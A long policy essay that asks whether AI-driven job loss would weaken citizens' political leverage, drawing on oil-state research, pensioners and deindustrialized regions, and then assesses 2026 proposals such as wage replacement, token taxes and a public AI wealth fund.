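Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and that companies treat skilled workers well because they are hard to replace. If most profits came from AI, spending on citizens and workers would no longer bring the same return. They compare this with the "resource curse," the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They think AI could be worse, because oil eventually runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

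Drago and Laine explain why a government might lose its financial reason to educate people, but voters have their own reasons to want schools. Parents would still care whether their children could read, whatever the effect on tax revenue. Drago and Laine also see stronger democratic institutions as part of the solution, so they disagree with more optimistic researchers partly about how well those institutions would hold up.

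In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the public could lose power without anyone planning to take it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. A country that keeps its officials and soldiers may fall behind a rival that automates them. Elections could continue while lawmakers relied on AI to write laws that few people understood. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of that money on lobbying, which would make the process harder to stop.

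Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with the most obvious remedy, having the government tax AI and share out the income. Today's governments depend on their citizens for revenue. If most people lived on public payments, citizens would instead depend on the government, which could threaten to withhold the money. The payments would protect people from poverty but might leave them with less political influence than they had as workers.

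Carvalho presents the most extreme version as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, he argues, which gave the two classes some obligations to each other. A rich family with advanced robots might need almost nobody. It could convert its car factory to make household robots and have them grow food on its land. There would be no wages or sales to tax, and the family would have no material interest in funding a basic income for everyone else.

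Carvalho also suggests that the leading AI companies could gain the kind of power that strikers once had. If a country's businesses depended on these companies' systems, the companies could halt its economy by cutting off access. The 1972 miners could keep coal from power stations for a few weeks, but they had to go without pay to do it, a constraint an AI company would not face.

Carvalho's example of the self-sufficient family is less convincing. Land, factories and data centers are hard to hide, and a government can still tax them when nobody buys or sells anything. The family would avoid taxes only if it could also defy or control the government. Carvalho may be right that this could happen, but it would take a political failure as well as a technological change.

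### Oil states as a test

The closest test of these ideas comes from rentier states. These states get most of their money from a resource such as oil, so they have little need to tax their people's work. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, even after he adjusted for income, region and other differences. He proposed three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces demands for representation. They can also afford stronger security forces. Finally, their people may be slower to move into the education and skilled jobs that have helped democracy elsewhere.

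Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it might have been even without oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such general tendency, and some results weakly suggested the opposite.

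Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, the political effect of a resource depends on who collects the money. AI companies' wealth would then make rulers independent of their people only if rulers could draw on it without needing public support.

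#### Rulers who share and rulers who do not

Oil-rich governments also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and neither was a democracy. In research cited by Drago and Laine, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog report that Oman spent heavily on public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small group around the president kept most of the money, and there were still 109 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010.

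Eibl and Hertog explain the difference partly by the danger of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat bought support with public services, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts. This is encouraging because it means people without economic value to their government can still get a share of its wealth. But it suggests that their share depends on being able to threaten revolt, which AI surveillance might prevent.

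Generous benefits do not guarantee political rights. Oil pays for public jobs and subsidies for Kuwait's citizens, who for decades elected a parliament that was unusually powerful for the region. In May 2024, the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

#### Norway and Alaska

Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Long before it found oil, it had capable officials, little corruption and a stable democracy, which dated from its independence in 1905. It now invests much of the oil money in a public fund, which by 2025 held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, also cited by Drago and Laine, suggests that Norway's early democracy helped. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

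That is good news for today's rich democracies, but Norway still depends on its people's work. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. We therefore can't learn from Norway how a democracy would fare without that dependence.

Alaska has shared its oil wealth more directly. Since 1982, it has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend from a public fund, and it has no state income tax. The payments are popular, and in a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on government services. But after oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he had the power to do so.

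Alaskans could still vote, sue and protest, so the cut was much less severe than the neglect in Equatorial Guinea. But the cut shows that a dividend's security depends on the political decision behind it. Alaska is also part of a country that needs its workers, and most Alaskan adults have jobs.

AI could make rulers less reliant on people's labor than oil has, because oil states still need workers, many of them from abroad, as well as soldiers and police. But many oil states were poor or undemocratic before they found oil, so their record may be too pessimistic a guide to countries with long-established elections. The evidence from oil gives some support to the leverage argument, but the effect isn't automatic and varies from place to place.

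### Reasons people might keep their influence

#### Pensioners

Retired people are a problem for the argument. They do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet politicians in rich democracies work hard to please them. Under the "triple lock", British governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by price growth, wage growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. No group of British workers has a similar guarantee. Pensioners have this influence because there are many of them and they vote at high rates.

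The usual reply is that pensioners live in a country that still needs other people's labor. Workers pay for pensions, and they accept the cost because they expect to retire too and would otherwise have to support their parents. Many people also feel that pensioners earned their income through decades of work, which a young person who had never had a job could not claim.

The reply is only partly convincing. People displaced by AI would have allies too, since most voters would have lost their jobs or know someone who had. If voters can protect a minority that does not work, they might do even more to protect a majority. Pensioners are good evidence that governments do not ignore everyone who produces nothing, but they are weaker evidence about a government that no longer needs workers, because every government that has paid pensions on a large scale has needed them.

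#### Votes and courts that outlast their origins

Even if elites first granted the vote out of fear, people may keep it after the fear fades. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that elites cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people from politics becomes harder once they have political parties to defend them. Courts and property rights also protect the rich, so elites would have their own reasons to keep them.

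History offers examples on both sides. France gave all men the vote in the 1848 revolution. Two years later, new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup in 1851. But these voting rights were very new, and France was poor by modern standards.

Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, argues that rich democracies are much harder to overturn than poor ones. In data from 1900 to 2017, few rich countries were dictatorships, and most of those that were exported oil. He gives two main reasons. Wealthy people object less to a tax when they have plenty left after paying it, and elections push politicians to deal with economic shocks before voters turn against the whole system.

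Deindustrialization gives his view some support. American factory employment fell from nearly 19.5 million in 1979 to about 12 million in 2014, and manufacturing's share of European jobs fell by more than half after 1970. Voters lost trust in politicians, and more of them turned to populist parties. But Boix found little evidence that any rich country had stopped being a democracy. Other industries were hiring throughout this period, however, so this history doesn't show whether democracy can survive the loss of most jobs.

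Boix's history also shows that being needed is not enough to give people influence. British industry employed huge numbers of unskilled workers in the early nineteenth century, yet most of them could not vote, and labor's share of national income fell from around 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Workers gained more influence later, as factory owners came to need skilled people and incomes became more equal. If useful work and political power were so weakly linked in the past, people might keep their power even after their work loses its value. But useful work may still be necessary for power without being sufficient, and the leverage argument depends only on its being necessary.

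Von Knebel cites research showing that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start declining, but does not protect it once decline has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that started to decline avoided a complete breakdown.

Money could also weaken elections without abolishing them. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of campaign donations until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. He worries that companies with few employees would oppose spending on health and education, which employers used to support because they needed healthy, educated workers. Even so, he thinks democracy is unlikely to break down in developed countries.

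#### Ownership

People could also keep economic power by owning some of the capital that replaces them. An accountant who loses her job but owns shares in AI companies would still have an income, and companies would still want her as a customer. Boix adds that AI might make it cheap for ordinary people to set up their own automated businesses, which could spread wealth more widely than it is now.

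Ownership of capital is currently spread very unevenly. Dorrell describes International Monetary Fund research finding that the highest-paid British workers also own the most wealth and would gain most from rising returns on capital. A displaced call center worker is unlikely to have enough shares to live on, so this objection is much stronger if governments spread ownership before most people lose their wages.

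Ownership also depends on politics, because shares are worth something only while courts enforce the owner's rights. Small shareholders would still have an advantage over people living on public benefits, because a government that took their shares would set a precedent that could alarm large shareholders as well.

#### New work

People may keep their leverage if they find new kinds of work. Earlier machines replaced people in some tasks but increased demand for human labor in others. In Dorrell's summary, the economist Daniel Susskind suggests that people may continue to prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, and may insist on human judgment in medicine and politics.

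When machines took over physical work, people moved to jobs that required more thinking. Carvalho doubts this will happen again, because AI can now do much of the thinking and there may be no other kind of work to move to. Demand for human teachers would help some people, but if most parents had little income, teachers' pay would depend on the same public money as everything else.

Jobs that survive because people prefer a human may also give workers little leverage. A strike by musicians would disappoint audiences but would not interrupt essential services such as electricity. Human judges, soldiers and election officials have more leverage because they can refuse unlawful orders. Keeping people in a few such positions might protect the public's influence more than keeping many people in ordinary jobs.

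### What deindustrialized regions can show

Deindustrialized regions seem to offer a direct test of this, because employers there stopped needing many workers. Workers lost bargaining power quickly. By 1985 British miners could no longer shut down power stations, and eastern German employers were leaving collective agreements within a few years of reunification. In American towns that competed with Chinese imports, workers held fewer union elections.

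People in deindustrialized regions kept their votes, and public money continued to reach them. The Ruhr's miners kept their subsidies for decades, and eastern Germans received some of the largest transfers in modern history. American towns hurt by imports won tariffs, though these did not bring back jobs. Turnout may have fallen a little where robots spread, but people did not withdraw from politics on a large scale.

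Workers can therefore keep political leverage long after losing their bargaining power, but this does not show that they would keep it in a country where AI had replaced most workers. The laws that protected voters in Gelsenkirchen also protected workers in Munich, whom the German government needed, so it could not easily have taken rights away from one group without alarming the other. The government also relied on human police, soldiers and tax officials, who could have refused to carry out its decisions.

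The money also came from other people's work. Suppose a country with 100 workers gives $30,000 a year to anyone who loses a job to automation. If 5 people lose their jobs, the other 95 each pay about $1,580 a year. If 60 people lose their jobs, the remaining 40 each pay $45,000, which few could afford. Most of the money would then have to come from the owners of AI, and neither the Ruhr nor eastern Germany shows whether a government could make such a small and powerful group pay.

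People displaced by AI would not necessarily be treated as badly as the worst-served factory towns, which held only a minority of their countries' populations. Most American voters did not need Trade Adjustment Assistance themselves, so Congress could let it lapse without much political risk. A program that most households relied on would be far harder to cut. The displaced would also include many professionals, whom politicians may find harder to ignore.

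A closed mine leaves a region with less to share, whereas AI could make a country much richer. In the example, giving 60 people $30,000 each would cost $1.8 million. That would be 18 percent of output if the country produced $10 million a year, but 9 percent if AI doubled its output. We can't tell from regions that relied on outside money how generous a country would be if support took such a small share of its own output.

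A majority can still fail to act together. Import competition pushed white areas of the United States toward conservative Republicans and nonwhite areas toward liberal Democrats, even though both had lost the same kinds of jobs. People who lose their jobs to AI might divide similarly, or blame immigrants or foreign competitors instead of demanding a share of the profits.

Job loss from AI would also differ from the Ruhr's, where miners' political protection weakened as their numbers fell. With AI, the number of displaced people would grow as their labor lost value, so their votes might become more powerful while their strikes became less effective, a combination no deindustrialized region has experienced.

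## Policies proposed for mass displacement by AI

During 2026, members of Congress, economists and AI companies proposed many plans for mass displacement. Some aim to keep people in work, some to replace their lost income, and others to give the public shares in AI companies or a say in what those companies do. None of the American bills is law, and supporters will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

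A plan should protect living standards and leave people able to defend the plan later, when they may have less leverage than they do now. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, and Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend by half, even though American employers still needed most workers and workers therefore had more leverage than they may have after mass displacement.

### Keeping people in work

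Equitable Growth concludes from the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance that future aid should match the number of people displaced, reach them quickly and let them decide what to do next. It also warns lawmakers not to use the aid as a bargaining chip, as they did with trade deals. The simplest way to speed up payments would be to help everyone who loses a job, without asking whether AI was the cause.

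A draft bill that Senator Ron Wyden released in October 2026 would set new minimum standards for unemployment benefits and create an allowance for jobseekers whom the current system misses, such as gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that benefits would last 52 weeks, twice as long as now, if unemployment jumped. The draft also includes "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them, so officials might again have to decide what caused each layoff. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, supports the bill.

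Requiring more than the current 60 days' notice of a mass layoff would cost the government little, and it would give people time to look for work or start a course before their pay stopped. Retraining helps a little. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, which combines 56 randomized American studies, found that offering someone a training place raised their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000.

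Other proposals would make it cheaper for companies to keep their staff. Anthropic describes an argument by Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research group, that the American tax code favors machines over people. A company can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but faces many restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers. Sharfuddin would let companies deduct all job-related training immediately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggests wage insurance and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs.

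Such tax breaks would become expensive as AI got cheaper. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $50,000, a $10,000 tax break is enough to save the job. If the price of the AI falls to $5,000, the tax break has to be $55,000.

Equitable Growth also wants the government to favor AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. This fits the payroll evidence, in which employment held up where people mainly used AI to help with their own work. But the distinction would be hard to write into law, because a program that helps a lawyer draft contracts this year might draft them alone the next. Some states are trying more direct rules. Brookings, an American think tank, points to requirements that a human take part in automated decisions and to a "right to retraining."

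A bill that Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced in August 2026 would have the government create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, and would tax AI companies to pay for them. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, according to his office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

Policies that preserve work can protect living standards while displacement is modest, but how much leverage workers keep depends on the job. People who care for the elderly could still pressure a government by striking, while those whose jobs exist only because of a tax break could not do so for long. The Ruhr's miners, however, defended subsidized jobs for decades through their votes and their union.

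### What replacing lost pay would cost

If many people cannot find work, the government will have to replace more of their income. The yearly cost as a share of GDP is roughly:

C = d × r × w

Here d is the share of workers displaced, r is the share of their pay that the government replaces, and w is wages and salaries as a share of GDP, about 42 percent in the United States. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in September 2026 that would replace at least 75 percent of lost pay for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The table also uses a 75 percent rate, but assumes that displaced workers need help for the whole year and used to earn average pay.

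| | 5% of workers displaced | 27% of workers displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, if GDP stays the same | 1.6% of GDP | 8.5% of GDP |
| Extra tax on the remaining workers' pay, if they cover the whole cost | 3.9% | 27.7% |
| Yearly cost, if GDP grows by 25% | 1.3% of GDP | 6.8% of GDP |
| Yearly cost, if GDP doubles | 0.8% of GDP | 4.3% of GDP |

The 27 percent is EIG's broad estimate of the share of workers highly exposed to AI, not a forecast of job losses. Those workers earn more than average, so replacing their pay would cost somewhat more than the table shows.

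Past programs relied heavily on taxes paid by people who still had jobs. That would be manageable with 5 percent of workers displaced. With 27 percent displaced, 5.4 times as many people would need help, but the tax on each remaining worker's pay to fund that help would be seven times as high because fewer people would be paying it. This tax would come on top of existing taxes, which would bring in less.

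Growth could make the cost much easier to bear, but only if the government taxed the people who gained from it. With 27 percent of workers displaced, employers would save pay worth 11.3 percent of GDP. If output stayed the same, the government would have to tax those savings at 75 percent to cover the cost. If AI also raised output by 25 percent and all of the increase went to owners of capital, their total gain would be 36.3 percent of the old GDP, and a tax of about 23 percent on that gain would be enough. If the government taxed only the remaining workers and their pay did not rise, growth would not reduce their tax bill.

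The money may also come too late. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that when AI first starts to replace workers, an AI monopoly's profits are too small to cover those workers' losses, so the government also has to tax people whose skills are in demand for building AI. Later, profits grow enough to cover the whole cost. Kelly's bill would start its fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, which would pay for only about three weeks of support in the 5 percent example.

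Jackson and Kanik also show that the tax on high earners depends on what the government promises displaced workers. If it promises only their old standard of living, the tax rises at first and then falls as the economy grows. If it promises them an equal share of the gains, the tax keeps rising.

A basic income, paid to everyone whether they work or not, would spread the money more widely. Paying about 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost around 10 percent of GDP, which is more than it would cost to replace 75 percent of pay for 27 percent of workers. Yet someone who lost a job paying $60,000 a year would get $12,000 a year from the basic income, compared with $45,000 under 75 percent wage replacement. Its main political advantage is that every voter would have a reason to defend it.

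### Taxing AI to pay for it

Several of these plans depend on a token tax, a tax on the use of AI. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the bill. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company that billed a customer $1,000 would owe $100 to the government of the country where the customer used the AI. The cloud company running the model would check the number of tokens. If it could not verify the number from the outside, it would apply a rate based on average use and inspect the model only as a last resort.

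A fixed charge per token would work badly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes the objections of one critic, Dave Friedman. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. The price of a token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge would soon far exceed the price. A tax set as a percentage of what customers pay avoids most of these problems. Casar's bill would tax either the value of the tokens a company sells or its AI revenue, whichever is higher.

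The more serious weakness is that a token tax is based on what a company spends on AI rather than what it saves on workers. Taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone across rich countries, according to Wossnig. If a company replaces a worker who cost $60,000 with AI that costs $6,000, the government loses about $20,000 in tax and collects $600 from a 10 percent token tax. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, in which case the government would not collect the $600 either.

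#### When the income arises abroad

Some critics say that a tax on American AI companies would mainly help their foreign competitors. Countries that import AI have a different problem, which is that much of the income from it goes to owners abroad. A British company that pays an American one to use its model can deduct the fee from its British profits, so Britain collects no corporate tax on that money.

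Wossnig simulated an automated economy to find out which taxes would still work. In a country that imports AI, such as Britain, taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing power and tokens largely missed the income that AI's foreign owners earned. Taxes on AI revenue earned inside the country and on license fees paid abroad did reach that income. In the standard version of the model, these fees amount to about an eighth of national output, and foreigners end up owning around 70 percent of the country's capital. If AI companies gain more power to set prices, the fees could rise to a quarter of output or more.

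Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would also reach this income, because the government would collect it where people use the AI. A tax on the computers that run AI would miss any in other countries. Their token tax is a percentage of sales, so it closely resembles the revenue tax that worked in Wossnig's model.

A country where the owners of AI companies live, like the United States, can tax them directly. In the simulation, wealth taxes greatly reduced inequality, while income taxes combined with a basic income hardly changed the distribution of wealth. When the simulated government promised a basic income without enough tax revenue, its debt grew rapidly. The size of the wealth taxes' effect is hard to believe, because they made wealth more equal than it is in any real country. The model also assumes that the economy always runs at full capacity, so it cannot show the effects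 of a slump.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) is a survey that uses a theoretical framework in which AI eventually does all essential work. Computers and robots then become the scarcest part of production, so nearly all income goes to the people who own them. Wossnig instead expects the most durable profits to come from owning the AI models. Growiec and colleagues are more likely to be right if many companies offer equally good models, and Wossnig if a few companies can keep charging high prices. A government that doesn't know which will happen would be safer taxing capital income broadly than relying on a token tax.

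OpenAI has also called for a shift toward taxing capital. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's April paper suggested higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as exploratory, so they commit the company to very little.

Income support could protect living standards if the taxes that fund it keep bringing in enough money. It does less to help people defend that support against cuts, because a government funded by AI companies would need its citizens less. Irwin and colleagues recognize this danger, so they want governments to pass a token tax early. That could help, but a later government could still repeal the tax or spend the money on other things.

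### Public ownership and a say in decisions

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would require the largest AI companies to give half of their stock to a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The bill had no co-sponsors by late September, but 69 percent of Americans in one survey supported the idea, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*.

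A payment of $1,000 would not replace anyone's wages. The total, about $350 billion a year, would cover roughly 13 percent of the cost of support in the 27 percent example. That total could grow a great deal if AI companies came to earn much of the country's income, though it could also shrink. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but a fund that owned half the stock would bear half of any fall in the stock's value.

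The fund would also have votes in the companies, and seven commissioners would use them to block decisions they thought harmful to the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* highlights how much power this would give so few people. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. Both could be right, because the commissioners could give the public a say it would otherwise lack, while a president who gained control of the commission would have great influence over the machines that had replaced most workers.

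Giving people their own shares would avoid putting so much power in one place. Amodei suggests investment accounts for everyone, and Growiec and colleagues consider broad ownership of capital one of the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Owners could go to court if a government tried to take their shares. But people who had just lost their jobs might have to sell their shares, and if most people sold, ownership would become concentrated again. The accounts would therefore probably need limits on withdrawals.

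Some politicians outside the American left are also interested in sharing the profits. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour politician Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. President Trump has spoken of AI companies "giving back something to the public," according to Fortune (2026), though this is far from a commitment to transfer shares.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes giving workers formal input into how their employers use AI, and passing on some of the gains as higher pay or shorter hours. Formal input is much weaker than the representation workers had in the Ruhr's coal industry, where they held as many board seats as shareholders, because an employer can listen to workers and still do what it had planned. Board seats would give workers more power over layoffs, but only while a company still had a workforce to elect representatives.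 They wouldn't help people who had already lost their jobs unless the law also let former employees or the wider public vote.
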